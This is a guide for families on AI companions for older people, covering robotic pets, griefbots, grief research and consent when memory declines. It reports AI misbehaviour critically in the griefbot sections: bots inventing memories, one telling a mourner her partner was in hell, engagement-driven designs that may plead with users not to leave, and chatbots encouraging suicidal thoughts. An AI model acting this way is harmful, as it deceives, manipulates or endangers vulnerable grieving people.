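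Sharing a robotic pet can also cause trouble. When one resident in the Japanese homes kept Paro to themselves, staff were to step in so that others could have a turn. But taking a beloved animal from someone who doesn't understand why can cause the anger seen on the Australian videos. Giving each person their own pet avoids the quarrel, but it doesn't help someone who hides the pet or won't put it down to eat, wash or sleep. Caregivers have reason to step in when the pet gets in the way of the person's own care. Enjoying looking after it is no cause for alarm, and one New Zealand caregiver thought Paro had given her relative a sense of purpose.

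Some people will worry about the pet. Paro cries when it does not get enough attention, according to the trial registration, and a person who takes it for a living seal may think it is hungry or ill, try to feed it, or believe it has died when the battery runs out. A helper can charge it out of sight, switch it off before bedtime and keep food away from it. If the person keeps worrying when the pet is out of the room, the family should end the trial period. A later section discusses whether it is wrong to let someone believe the pet is alive.

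Taking away a robotic pet that the person has grown fond of can do harm, as the depression scores in New Zealand suggest. The family or care home should decide before the first session with a borrowed robot whether the person can keep it if they like it. If not, the family or home should have a cheaper robotic pet ready and introduce it while the borrowed one is still there.

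## Deciding whether a widowed person should use a griefbot

A griefbot imitates someone the widowed person has lost, so it raises questions that a talking robot or a robotic cat does not. No trial appears to have measured whether using one changes the course of grief. Most of the people researchers have interviewed about griefbots were young and had lost a grandparent or parent. A family considering one for an 80-year-old widow has to rely on those interviews, research into how people usually grieve, and information about how the products work.

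### How a griefbot is made

Some digital memorials only play back what a person recorded while alive. The person tells stories under headings such as childhood or advice for the family, and software finds the right one when a relative asks a question. The term "griefbot" usually refers to software that generates new sentences. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) describes a trial of both kinds, in which the testers uploaded their own messages, videos and voice notes. The archives were calmer to use but rigid. The generative bots repeated the testers' phrases stiffly and sometimes put cheerful emojis into a conversation about death.

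To make a griefbot, a relative uploads the dead person's texts, emails or recordings and describes their character and relationships. The service adds this material to the instructions for a large language model, or uses it to retrain the model slightly. When the widowed person types a message, the model writes a reply word by word, predicting what someone fitting that description would be likely to say next. Another program can read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice modelled on old recordings. Users don't need a specialised service. Of the 26 people interviewed for *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), 17 had used Doubao, a general Chinese chatbot.

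A griefbot can be built from very little personal material. For Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a journalist used about a dozen emails and letters and a 100-word description to recreate a father who had died 12 years earlier. Some replies were convincing, but others, such as a line about "the Parkinson's that plagued my later years", sounded like a newspaper because the model had learned nearly all its language from other people's writing.

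This is also why a griefbot produces things the dead person never said. Eugenia Kuyda's first bot of a dead friend could only pick the most suitable of his real messages, but a language model can write new ones. If a widow mentions a holiday that nobody described to the model, it will usually generate something a husband might plausibly say about a holiday. One woman in Li and Lan's study showed an old photograph to a bot of her grandmother, and it replied with a detailed story about a scarf on a windy day. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the bot had made it up.

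Invented replies can also hurt the user. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recount in *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* that a bot of Christi Angel's dead partner told her he was in hell, which greatly distressed her as a practising Christian. Rebuilding the bot may not help. Julia Stoyanovich, director of New York University's Center for Responsible AI, warns in NYU Tandon's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that the same process can give an entirely different result the next day.

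### Speaking about the dead or as the dead

A griefbot can speak about a dead husband ("He loved the sea") or as him ("I love the sea"). *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) calls the first a representation and the second a reincarnation. A representation seems safer because it keeps reminding the user that the speaker is not the husband.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference with 16 people aged 22 to 50. Most had lost a grandparent, and none had lost a spouse. Each participant described the dead person, then chatted over Zoom for about 20 minutes with each version, in random order. A researcher pasted every message into ChatGPT, then checked and lightly edited the reply, so answers took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants knew the researcher was doing this.

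Most participants preferred the first-person version, which spoke as the dead relative, because it felt closer. One woman said it gave her the closure she needed. CU Boulder's own account, *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, reports this preference "across the board", but the paper describes a woman who preferred the third-person version, which spoke about the relative, because the other was almost too real. Several participants addressed even the third-person version as Grandma or Grandpa. So a family can't count on third-person wording to stop a widow from talking to the bot as if it were her husband.

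Participants cared more about tone than about facts. One man disengaged when a bot of his stepfather greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. A wife of 50 years knows her husband's speech far better than most grandchildren know a grandparent's. A bot of him may therefore fail more often with her, or affect her more when it succeeds.

All 16 participants in one study said they would use the technology again, but almost all feared its effect on grieving relatives. One thought her brother could become addicted to looking for answers about a death. The study covered a single session in which a person checked every reply, and it did not measure grief before or afterwards, so it provides little evidence about a widow who uses a griefbot alone every evening.

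### How people usually grieve for a spouse

Most widowed people recover without treatment. *The Psychobiology of Bereavement and Health* summarises research that followed people from before their spouse's death. About 66% were resilient, though most of them still had periods of yearning and pain. Another 10% had been depressed and improved, 14.5% had chronic depression, and 9% had chronic grief. If a widowed person improves while using a griefbot, they might well have improved without it.

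Thinking about the dead person also tends to become less painful. Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to track their daily ups and downs. The study is unpublished, but Scientific American reports that people at first felt more grief when they thought of their spouse than they did on other days. After two years, most felt less grief than average when they thought of their spouse. A griefbot that a widow finds unbearable in the second month might be bearable in the second year, although she may no longer want it by then.

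A minority of widowed people develop prolonged grief disorder. The WHO's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, defines it as persistent longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, along with intense emotional pain such as guilt, anger or numbness. The grief must last at least six months, clearly exceed what the person's culture expects, and seriously impair daily life. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, sets the minimum at 12 months.

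Estimates of how common prolonged grief disorder is vary with the sample and how researchers apply the criteria. Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder*, found rates from 1.5% to 15.3% among bereaved adults, with a median of 6.9%. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* gives a pooled estimate of 9.8% after mostly nonviolent deaths. Friedland, Stripling and Crocker (2024), in *Prolonged Grief Disorder in Adults Over 65*, found rates from 0.5% to 21% in that age group. An older widow probably doesn't have the disorder, but it is common enough for a relative to check for it.

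The disorder is worth checking for because intense grief that doesn't ease is associated with earlier death. Aarhus University's *Persistent intense grief can affect the lifespan of the bereaved* describes a ten-year study of 1,735 bereaved Danes, two-thirds of whom had lost a partner. A companion that makes a widow less lonely may do little for her grief. *Emotional vs. social loneliness and prolonged grief* (Vedder, O'Connor and Boelen, 2025) found that over the four years after a spouse's death, worse grief symptoms predicted more emotional loneliness later, but loneliness did not predict worse grief.

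The ideas of continuing bonds and making sense of a loss are useful for judging a griefbot. Many mourners keep a continuing bond, an inner relationship with the dead person, for example by talking to a photograph, and this can be healthy. Hatherley and colleagues note that people often hide it for fear that others will think them unwell. But Undark's *Do 'Griefbots' Help Mourners Deal With Loss?* points out that a strong bond helps only when the mourner can make sense of the loss.

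In the dual-process model of the psychologists Stroebe and Schut, healthy grieving involves moving back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding life. A widow might cry over letters in the morning and learn to do the household accounts in the afternoon. Doing only one or the other raises the risk of prolonged grief. A griefbot could help someone who avoids all thought of the death, but it could also keep someone who already thinks of little else from doing anything new. It might also interfere with the accounts if the widow asks her simulated husband which bills to pay and it confidently makes up an answer.

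### The imagined conversation in grief therapy

Supporters of griefbots often compare them to the empty-chair exercise, an established technique in grief therapy. The therapist asks the mourner to imagine the dead person in the room and speak to them, then to answer as the dead person, switching back and forth between the two roles. The therapist may suggest a line or encourage the mourner to say more. People use the exercise to express anger, forgive, or say goodbye. Hatherley and colleagues cite studies in which it reduced symptoms of complicated grief.

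Hatherley and colleagues argue that a griefbot could extend this method. A therapist might start with a letter to the dead person, then try the empty chair, and introduce a bot only when the mourner can cope with something more vivid. The mourner could then gradually use the bot less, as a way of saying goodbye. Making the bot might also help, much as assembling a scrapbook does, because the mourner has to decide what the dead person was like. Hatherley and colleagues call for research on whether this works, and they do not claim that current products are ready for it.

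Evidence for the empty-chair exercise can't simply carry over to griefbots, least of all to one that a widowed person uses alone. In the exercise, the mourner supplies both sides of the conversation, and finding the dead person's answer is much of the therapeutic work. A griefbot uses a language model to supply that answer, which may be a useful surprise or something distressing, like the message about hell. A therapist is also present during the exercise and can end it, whereas a widowed person can use a griefbot alone at three in the morning.

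### What happens with longer use

Li and Lan interviewed 26 people aged 17 to 40 in China who had talked to a griefbot for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. Half had lost a grandparent and seven had lost a parent. One woman had lost her boyfriend, but nobody was listed as widowed. The researchers recruited the participants on social media and spoke to each for 40 minutes to an hour.

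These users worked hard to keep the imitation believable. They chose which memories to enter and corrected replies that sounded wrong. One man excused memory lapses by the bot imitating his uncle, reasoning that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age. Many found comfort. One woman had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real. Another called the bot a crutch. Many were wary of relying on it too much, and its mistakes sometimes reminded them that they were talking to a program.

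For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, recruited mainly through social media and chatbot forums. Only five had used a simulation of the dead person; the others had used the companion app Replika as a friend or romantic partner. Scientific American nevertheless presents the study as showing that digital ghosts helped all ten. It also reports that participants rated the bots above even close friends, but the one woman, who had simulated her father, said that talking to friends and family was more effective.

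Only one of the ten was a widower. He used Replika as a romantic partner rather than to simulate his wife, and described it as more like a replacement for her. A man who had simulated his fiancée eight years after her death said he used the bot to refresh his memory of her, not to connect with the bot itself. He also warned that someone in acute grief might use such a bot in a way that harmed them. These two men come closest to the situation of a widowed person, and they used the technology for almost opposite purposes.

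None of these studies had a control group, tracked grief scores over time, or focused on widowed people over 65, and all relied on volunteers.

A trial of another online product shows why user satisfaction is not enough evidence that a griefbot eases grief. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 177 people aged 60 or older with symptoms of prolonged grief to an eight-part self-help programme or an information brochure. Users rated the programme highly, and 61% completed at least five parts. Four months later, grief had eased in both groups, and the difference between them was about half a point on a scale from 11 to 55, well within what chance could produce. Griefbots work differently and might do better or worse, but they need the same kind of randomised trial.

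### The case for and against

Comfort is the most obvious reason to use a griefbot. The woman in Xygkou and colleagues' study found hers most useful late at night, when she was alone and didn't want to repeat herself to friends. Older widowed people may have fewer friends to talk to, since many of their contemporaries have died. But much of this comfort comes from being able to talk at night and repeat oneself freely, and a companion that doesn't imitate the dead spouse could provide that with less risk.

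A griefbot may offer more to someone with things left unsaid. The Scientific American journalist asked the bot why the father had been so selfish, and came away more sympathetic to him and less attached to an old grievance. A widow whose husband died suddenly after a quarrel might want a similar conversation. But a program designed to please its user will readily produce forgiveness, and she may come to doubt it because it came so easily. She could instead write a letter and read it aloud at the grave, which would let her say the same things without a program answering for him.

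But a griefbot may change how she remembers him. One of Li and Lan's interviewees said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she didn't want him to become like that. People idealise the dead without any technology, but a griefbot, unlike a photograph, can invent new events in a marriage. The scarf story is more worrying than a little flattery because the woman could no longer tell her own memories from the program's inventions. An older person whose memory is already less certain might find this even harder.

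Critics also fear that a griefbot helps people avoid the fact of the death. Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors prescribe antidepressants to grieving people without worrying whether the resulting grief is natural, and that griefbots should likewise be judged by whether they work. That is a fair answer to the complaint about naturalness, but antidepressants went through controlled trials before doctors prescribed them, and griefbots have not. Xygkou and colleagues found some reassuring evidence that having a safe place to talk seemed to make mourners more able to socialise. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026), in *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, conclude from news reports and interviews that people can use the same technology either to flee from a loss or to work through it. It therefore makes sense for relatives to notice how the widowed person spends the rest of the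 day.

Ending the conversations may feel like a second loss. A company can close, raise its prices or change the model overnight. One of Xygkou and colleagues' participants, who used Replika as a friend, became very frustrated when its replies turned strange. Depression scores rose after researchers in New Zealand took back the robotic seals, and losing a griefbot that speaks in a husband's voice may be harder. Hatherley and colleagues propose a planned, gradual ending, which might soften the loss, but nobody has tested this with griefbots.

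Companies also have a financial interest in keeping people from ending their use of a griefbot. Nieto McAvoy found that they make money through subscriptions, free versions with paid upgrades, and partnerships with insurers and care providers, and warns that the services collect emotional data to keep people engaged. One company, You, Only Virtual, promises that users will never have to say goodbye, while Seance AI intends its bot for short-term use. A widow can ignore a renewal notice more easily than a message in which a bot imitating her husband seems to beg her not to leave. Hatherley and colleagues point out that drug companies also profit from dependence and that societies respond with regulation. Until griefbots have comparable rules, widowed people can protect themselves by avoiding any service that sends unprompted messages, carries advertising or charges for a year in advance.

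For most widowed people, these arguments favour real recordings, letters and human company over a griefbot. The case for a griefbot is strongest when a mentally well person asks for it, has a particular thing to say and intends to stop using it.

### What the dead spouse agreed to

Writing private messages to his wife does not mean that a husband agreed to be imitated by a chatbot. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) would require that the person intended this before death, that both sides consented, and that the service limits how it uses the data and who can access it. Few people now in their eighties will have left instructions about this. If the husband objected, even in passing, the family should respect that. If he never mentioned it, his widow has to judge what he would have thought, and her wish for comfort may bias her judgement.

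Hatherley and colleagues note that a griefbot can misrepresent a dead person even if he consented to it, for instance because he left too few messages. Others can go as far as forgiving a killer on a dead person's behalf. Scientific American reported that at the American sentencing of the man who shot Chris Pelkey, a video avatar of Pelkey forgave the killer in a speech written by Pelkey's sister. She said it was what her more forgiving brother would have said, and she may have been right, but he could not correct her.

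A griefbot built from the widow's short description of her husband reveals much less than one built from his whole email account, which also contains other people's secrets. One of Li and Lan's interviewees kept her grandmother's private affairs out of the bot for this reason. Children should have a say before anyone uploads letters about them or clones their father's voice. A daughter may find the result unbearable even if it comforts her mother, and nobody should play it at a family dinner without asking.

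### When the widowed person has dementia

The main defence of griefbots is that users know they are talking to a program, but a widow with dementia who hears her husband's voice may not know this. People in the interview studies did know, and chose to pretend otherwise for a while. Hatherley and colleagues compare this to taking part in a play, and say that therapists already advise against imagined conversations for people with symptoms of delusion.

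The closest established practice to a griefbot is simulated presence therapy, in which some care homes play people with dementia a recording of a relative's voice. The recording is often one side of a telephone call about happy memories, with pauses for replies. The few trials of it have been small, and it is still unclear whether it calms people. The relative is also usually alive and may still visit, so even good results would be weak evidence about the effects of hearing a dead spouse's voice.

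*The Sound of Grief* distinguishes between a voicemail that a grandfather left, which is his own voice and words, and an AI message, which puts someone else's words into an imitation of his voice. The paper is about mourners in general, and it found no scientific studies even of listening to real recordings of the dead. But a family can check a voicemail in advance and play the same 30 seconds every time, while it can't check what a griefbot will generate next.

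A widow who forgets that her husband has died may ask the bot when he is coming home. If it answers "soon", she may wait at the door or refuse to go to bed. If it answers that he is dead, she may hear the news as if for the first time, and in his own voice. A vague answer may only make her ask again. Carers who are asked this sometimes respond by asking her about him. A bot could do the same, but a carer can also see her face, hold her hand and make her tea.

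Families should not use a bot that speaks as a dead spouse with someone who has dementia. No study shows that a griefbot would soothe the person, and the possible harm is serious. Some relatives will understandably feel that a peaceful evening justifies the illusion, especially if nothing else helps. A real recording of the spouse is a more cautious thing to try, but only if the person already enjoys photographs and stories of the spouse, and with someone familiar in the room. If the person starts to search for the spouse or becomes distressed, the family should stop playing the recording.

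### Conditions for a time-limited trial

The widowed person should be the one who wants to try a griefbot. If a son who misses his father gives one to his mother as a surprise, it could hurt her badly. It is also sensible to wait at least six months after the death, though this figure is a cautious guess that has not been tested. O'Connor regards people in the first shock of loss as the most vulnerable, because many are still half convinced that the dead person is present.

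Some people should not try a griefbot without a therapist, including anyone with signs of prolonged grief disorder, severe trauma from the death, or delusions, and anyone whose faith rules out even pretending to talk to the dead. Robert Neimeyer, a grief therapist who worked on the study with Xygkou, also includes people who are constantly anxious about losing others. He estimates that they make up 7 to 10% of the bereaved and thinks they are the most likely to become addicted.

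Before starting, the widow could write her husband a letter or listen to a real recording of him, which may be all she needs. If she still wants the bot, the following limits make it easier to stop:

- Write down what she hopes to say or ask, and the date of the last session. Three or four weeks is long enough to find out whether it helps.
- Begin with text. Add a voice only if the text leaves her calmer, and let someone else hear the voice first.
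- Keep to about 20 minutes, twice a week, at a time when a friend or relative is free to talk afterwards.
- Turn off notifications, pay by the month at most, and find out beforehand how to delete the bot and the uploaded material.
- Treat every new "memory" as invented unless a person or a document confirms it, and never ask the bot about money, medicines or the will.
- Have her note how she feels after each session and again the next morning. Comfort that is gone by breakfast is a poor reason to continue.

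The last session with the griefbot should include a goodbye, if the widowed person wants one. They should then go at least two weeks without the bot before deciding whether to delete it. If they seem no different without it, they probably don't need it. If they can't bear to stop, someone should help them find a therapist rather than extend the subscription.

### When to call a grief clinician

A griefbot is no treatment for prolonged grief disorder. The widowed person should see a doctor or grief therapist, whether or not they use a bot, if any of the following applies:

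- More than six months after the death, longing or preoccupation still dominates most days, and they can't manage meals, bills or seeing people.
- They have come to believe that the bot is their spouse, or that their spouse is sending messages through it.
- They avoid every reminder of the death, or talk to the bot in order not to think about it.
- Guilt or anger gets worse after the conversations.
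- They drink more, stop taking their medicines or lose a lot of weight.

A widowed person who talks of wanting to die, or of joining their spouse, needs urgent help the same day. No one should leave that conversation to a chatbot, since some chatbots have encouraged users' suicidal thoughts.

Hearing a dead husband's voice or sensing him in the room is not by itself a sign of illness. Scientific American mentions a study in which about a third of people in early grief felt that the dead person had contacted them. Keeping a griefbot secret may only mean the user is embarrassed.

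Treatment for prolonged grief has much better evidence behind it than any griefbot. A review of 169 randomised trials, summarised in epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026), found moderately strong evidence that individual psychotherapy improves grief disorder and depression in bereaved adults. Evidence for self-help and peer support was conflicting or insufficient, or showed no benefit. *Group Vs Individual Grief-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Older Adults* (Komischke, Boelen and colleagues, 2026) describes individual grief-focused cognitive behavioural therapy as well established, so that is the treatment to ask for by name. A widow who has already used a griefbot can bring the conversations to her first appointment, because they may show the therapist what she still wants to say to her husband.

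## Obtaining consent when memory or judgement is declining

A widow with early dementia may be able to decide whether she wants a talking robot in her kitchen but not whether to sign a two-year contract for it. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. So neither a dementia diagnosis nor a doctor's finding that she can no longer manage her investments is enough to determine whether she can consent to a companion.

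### The usual test

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these because of an impairment of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that decision. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of saying yes, saying no and not deciding. It is enough for the person to understand a simple explanation with pictures and retain it briefly, so a decision may still be valid if the person forgets the conversation a few hours later.

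Some versions of the test add appreciation, which means recognising that the information applies to oneself. Northern Ireland's law includes it, according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). American clinicians commonly use four abilities described by psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The wording of state laws varies. Suppose a man correctly explains that a robot can remind people to take their pills, but insists that he never forgets his, even though three days' worth sit untouched in front of him. He understands the information but does not appreciate that it applies to him. An English assessor would probably treat this as a failure to use or weigh the information.

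Families tend to question an older relative's capacity to consent only when the relative refuses. English law presumes that an adult has capacity, and an unwise choice does not prove that they lack it. A widow who refuses a robot her son has already bought may simply not want it. If her memory is poor, her capacity should be checked just as carefully when she agrees eagerly as when she refuses.

According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can assess a person's capacity to make straightforward daily decisions, but harder decisions may need a professional. Having a robotic cat is a straightforward daily decision. Using a device that sends health information to a clinic is less straightforward, and if relatives disagree about it, they should ask someone outside the family to assess capacity.

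### Five decisions in one device

Setting up a talking robot can take only a few minutes, but tapping "agree" a few times may involve at least five decisions. Someone whose memory or judgement is declining may be able to make some of these decisions but not others.

| Decision | What the person needs to understand | A question that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Having it at home | What it does, that it may speak first, and that it can go back | What would you do if you got tired of it? |
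| Being recorded | When it can hear or see her and her visitors | Could it hear a friend who came for tea? |
| Letting it remember | That the company stores what she tells it, perhaps for years | What would you rather it didn't keep? |
| Sharing information | Who would learn what, and what they might do about it | Who would find out if you said you felt ill? |
| Spending money | The price, the length of the contract and how to end it | What happens when the year is up? |

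For a person whose memory or judgement is declining, whether to have the robot at home is usually the easiest decision, because she can see and hear what she is choosing. Deciding whether to share her data is harder, because she cannot see it being shared and the consequences may come months later. A long subscription requires her to compare the price with her income and think about a renewal date. She may therefore be able to choose the robot while someone else handles the contract.

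People who can make all five decisions also give different answers to them. Clara Berridge, a social work researcher at the University of Washington, surveyed American adults aged 21 to 92 in June 2020. *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that 53% would probably or definitely want a companion robot to read their facial expressions, but only 15% were comfortable with one recording their conversations. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that 58% in the same survey were comfortable with their main supporter recording audio at home to detect changes in brain health. The questions were worded differently, but people seem to care what a recording is for and who will hear it, so consent to audio recording for a health check does not cover a robot recording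 conversations.

Intuition Robotics promises in its ethics code to ensure that ElliQ users understand what they are agreeing to share. Berlinger and colleagues reproduce the code but give no evidence on how often users understand. If a user's memory is failing, the family or agency should check the user's understanding for itself. The risk to financial data is smaller because ElliQ cannot access such data, even if the user asks it to.

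Some devices may not let the user make these choices separately. An agency that supplies the Hyodol doll, for example, should ask the maker whether the reports to the guardian and welfare centre can be turned off. If they can't, a person who wants the doll but refuses the monitoring has not consented to using Hyodol.

### What older people want

The 825 people in the *Control Matters* analysis had an average age of 64, and about a quarter reported memory problems or had seen a doctor about their memory. Nearly all (94%) said that being able to pause a device for privacy was very or extremely important, and 84% said the same about trying a technology before deciding to keep it. Three-quarters wanted occasional reminders of what the technology collects, and two-thirds wanted their supporter to check whether they had changed their mind. The sample was 96% white, unusually well educated and very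 comfortable with computers, so the percentages may not hold for other groups.

A smaller study asked people who already had mild Alzheimer's disease. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, gives the answers of 29 people, one of whom skipped the first question:

| Wish | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring me | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To be asked again, in case my feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |
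| To stop using it if I become uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To pause it when I want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |

Secret monitoring would go against what almost all of them wanted. Five people did not want anyone to ask them again, perhaps because repeated questions about a failing memory are tiring or upsetting. A family can ask early on how often the person wants to discuss the subject again.

*Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that 69% of respondents, and 76% of those over 64, thought a talking companion robot would not make them less lonely. A similar share (69%) would be uncomfortable if their supporter let them believe that a companion was human once they had dementia. Respondents were making predictions after seeing pictures of two robots, and 80% of them lived with someone, so a widow living alone might answer differently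 after a week with the device. Still, the survey gives relatives no reason to assume that she would have wanted one.

### Planning while the person can still choose

Berridge and her colleagues built Let's Talk Tech, a web tool to help a person with early dementia and a supporter discuss these choices. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) describes its four modules, on location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and AI companion robots. Each module explains what the technology does, sets out its main benefits and risks, and prompts the pair to discuss them. The person then records whether they would accept the technology, refuse it or accept it on conditions, and whether they would prefer something else. The pair get a written summary that they can edit later.

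Of 110 people with mild Alzheimer's disease who were invited, 33 enrolled with a supporter and 29 completed the study. About half the pairs found the conversation uncomfortable, but all thought it was worth having. Supporters' knowledge of the person's wishes became 30.5% more accurate, according to Berridge's 2024 slides. This is encouraging because a relative who misunderstands those wishes will later make the wrong decisions for the person. However, the study had no control group. A randomised trial of the tool, listed as *A tool to help families make decisions about technology use*, has a target enrolment of 240 people but no published results yet.

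The pilot has limits that matter for widowed people. All but one of the pairs were couples living together, so the person with dementia had the help of a spouse who knew them well. A widow may have to do this with a son who visits twice a year. Some participants remained unsure what a companion robot could do, and several supporters wanted more help imagining future situations. A general written description of robots is therefore a poor substitute for showing people one.

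More than one person should have a copy of the written wishes. *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a later study of 15 pairs. Ten supporters wanted to share the summary with other family members, and eight wanted to share it with clinicians. Thirty of the 32 clinicians surveyed wanted to see their patients' summaries. A second copy also helps if the organiser dies first.

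### How to ask

Ideally, someone other than the organiser, such as a friend or a nurse, should ask for consent, because it is hard to refuse a gift from a daughter who looks worried. They should ask at the time of day when the older person is most alert and check that hearing aids and glasses are in place. If an infection or a new drug has made the older person confused, the decision can wait. Berridge and colleagues found that people with mild Alzheimer's disease often tired after 30 to 35 minutes of questions, so five decisions may need two visits.

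Consent discussions should take place with the device present, so that the person can hear it speak, interrupt it and switch it off. The person should also see an actual alert on the relative's phone, since "data sharing" means little to most people. The discussion should include a real alternative, such as a weekly call from a friend, and make it clear that the person can choose neither. One participant in the pilot said that merely offering a technology can feel like an argument for it.

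Asking the person to repeat the explanation in their own words, as in the consent step of Baycrest's ElliQ trial, shows more about their understanding than a nod does. They might say, "So it tells my son if I say I've fallen, but not what I say about him." If part of the answer is wrong, whoever is seeking consent can explain that part more simply and ask again. If it is still wrong on another day, the person probably can't make that decision, though they may be able to make the others.

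The person should first try the device for a week or two, which is enough time to find out whether they like it. The trial should start with the camera, stored memories and sharing switched off wherever the product allows it, and each should be turned on only after the person separately agrees to it.

**Record wishes for later.** A page is enough, in the person's own words where possible, with the date and the names of those present. It should cover:

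- where the device may be, and when it must be off
- what it may record and remember
- who may receive which information, and who may not
- how much it may cost
- how the person shows that they are annoyed or frightened
- what should happen if they later seem to enjoy something they have refused, or dislike something they have accepted

**The family should set dates to ask for consent again.** A reasonable schedule is after a week, after a month and then every three months, though no study has tested it. The family should also ask again after a hospital stay, when someone new starts to receive alerts, or when an update adds a function. Agreeing to video calls should not count as agreeing to ElliQ's newer fall-risk tests, even though both use the camera.

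It is particularly important to ask again for consent to recording. *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia* cites a study in which people with mild cognitive impairment struggled to remember that they had a Google voice assistant at home. Someone who has forgotten the microphone can't decide to pause it. Some carers in that study put laminated instructions beside the device. A similar card could state in large letters that the machine listens, who receives its messages and how to turn it off. The card would also warn visitors, who have not agreed to be recorded, and some American states forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it consents.

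### Deciding for someone who cannot

A relative can't consent on a user's behalf just because they pay for the device or are next of kin. In England, the person may have signed a lasting power of attorney, which names someone to decide for them. One kind covers money and another covers health and welfare, so a son who can pay the subscription from his mother's account can't necessarily decide who receives her health information. A court can also appoint a deputy to make decisions. Without an attorney or deputy, whoever provides care can usually make everyday choices in the person's best interests, and a court can settle a serious dispute. In the United States, authority depends on state law and the wording of any document the person has signed.

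A substitute decision-maker takes over only the decisions that the person can't make. *Quality statement 4* from NICE, which sets standards for health and social care in England, advises finding out the person's past and present wishes, feelings, values and beliefs, including from advance care plans, and consulting family, carers and advocates. American law often starts slightly differently, with what the person would have chosen, and turns to their best interests when nobody knows. For a companion robot, both approaches usually involve reading what the person wrote, asking people who knew them and watching how they respond now.

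Past and present wishes can conflict. Suppose a woman wrote that she never wanted "a talking gadget", but now has moderate dementia and laughs with one every afternoon. Her present pleasure is a good reason to let her have it, since she is the one who lives with it. If she also refused to let her children hear her conversations, that refusal should stand, because her laughter isn't evidence that she has changed her mind about being overheard when she would no longer know it was happening.

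### Assent and dissent

Assent and dissent are signs of willingness or refusal from a person who can't give full consent. A recent change in British law gives these signs more weight, though in cases about confinement in care. From 2014, the courts had in effect treated people who lacked legal capacity to decide on their care as unable to consent to being confined, but the UK Supreme Court overruled that approach in June 2026. A person who has a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can show whether they are happy with them may now give or withhold "valid consent" by expressing their feelings. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt.

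The UK Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on deprivation of liberty offers useful reasoning for judging how a person responds to a robot, although it does not cover robots. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, explain that silence can count as tacit consent if the person understands the situation and has had a realistic chance to object. A woman alone all day with a robot she can't switch off has no such chance. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), adds that compliance is not automatically consent, because sedating drugs, fear of consequences, perceived pressure and not wanting to be a burden can hide a person's real wishes.

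Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects far fewer formal authorisations of confinement, so fewer people will have the safeguards that come with them. AI companions carry a similar danger, because the relative who judges that the user is content may be the one who wants to keep the device.

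For that reason, dissent should count for more than assent. Clear dissent should be enough to switch the device off. The person may show it by covering the robot, turning it to the wall, whispering near it, leaving the room or unplugging it. Sometimes the cause is only the volume or the time of day, so it is fair to try once more in different conditions, but not to keep pressing the person every day. Assent is enough to keep a companion in the room if it is otherwise in the person's interests. It does not justify recording or sharing, because a person who smiles at a robot is responding to its company and may not know that it sends a report to her daughter's phone.

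### When the device reports to the family

Parents and children often disagree about monitoring. Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and ten of their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. The children liked each technology more than their mothers did and underestimated how well their mothers could understand it. The study is small and did not cover AI companions, but the same pattern is plausible with them, since monitoring through a companion would also reassure the child while reducing the mother's privacy.

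Older people have practical reasons to object to monitoring. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* wanted to turn it off when they had guests, and feared that children who knew too much would start the conversation about leaving home. That fear has some basis. Berridge and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of dementia care in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict people's movements, take away privileges and visit less often.

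A monitored person may also need to complain about whoever arranged the monitoring. In an informal 2021 survey reported in Berridge's slides, 36 of 41 Washington State investigators of suspected abuse of vulnerable adults had worried that a recording device might stop their visits being private. Thirty-one had not known what to recommend when someone lacked the capacity to consent to monitoring. The figures don't show how often relatives misuse devices, but they are a good reason for a care worker to switch off or unplug a companion before asking how things are at home.

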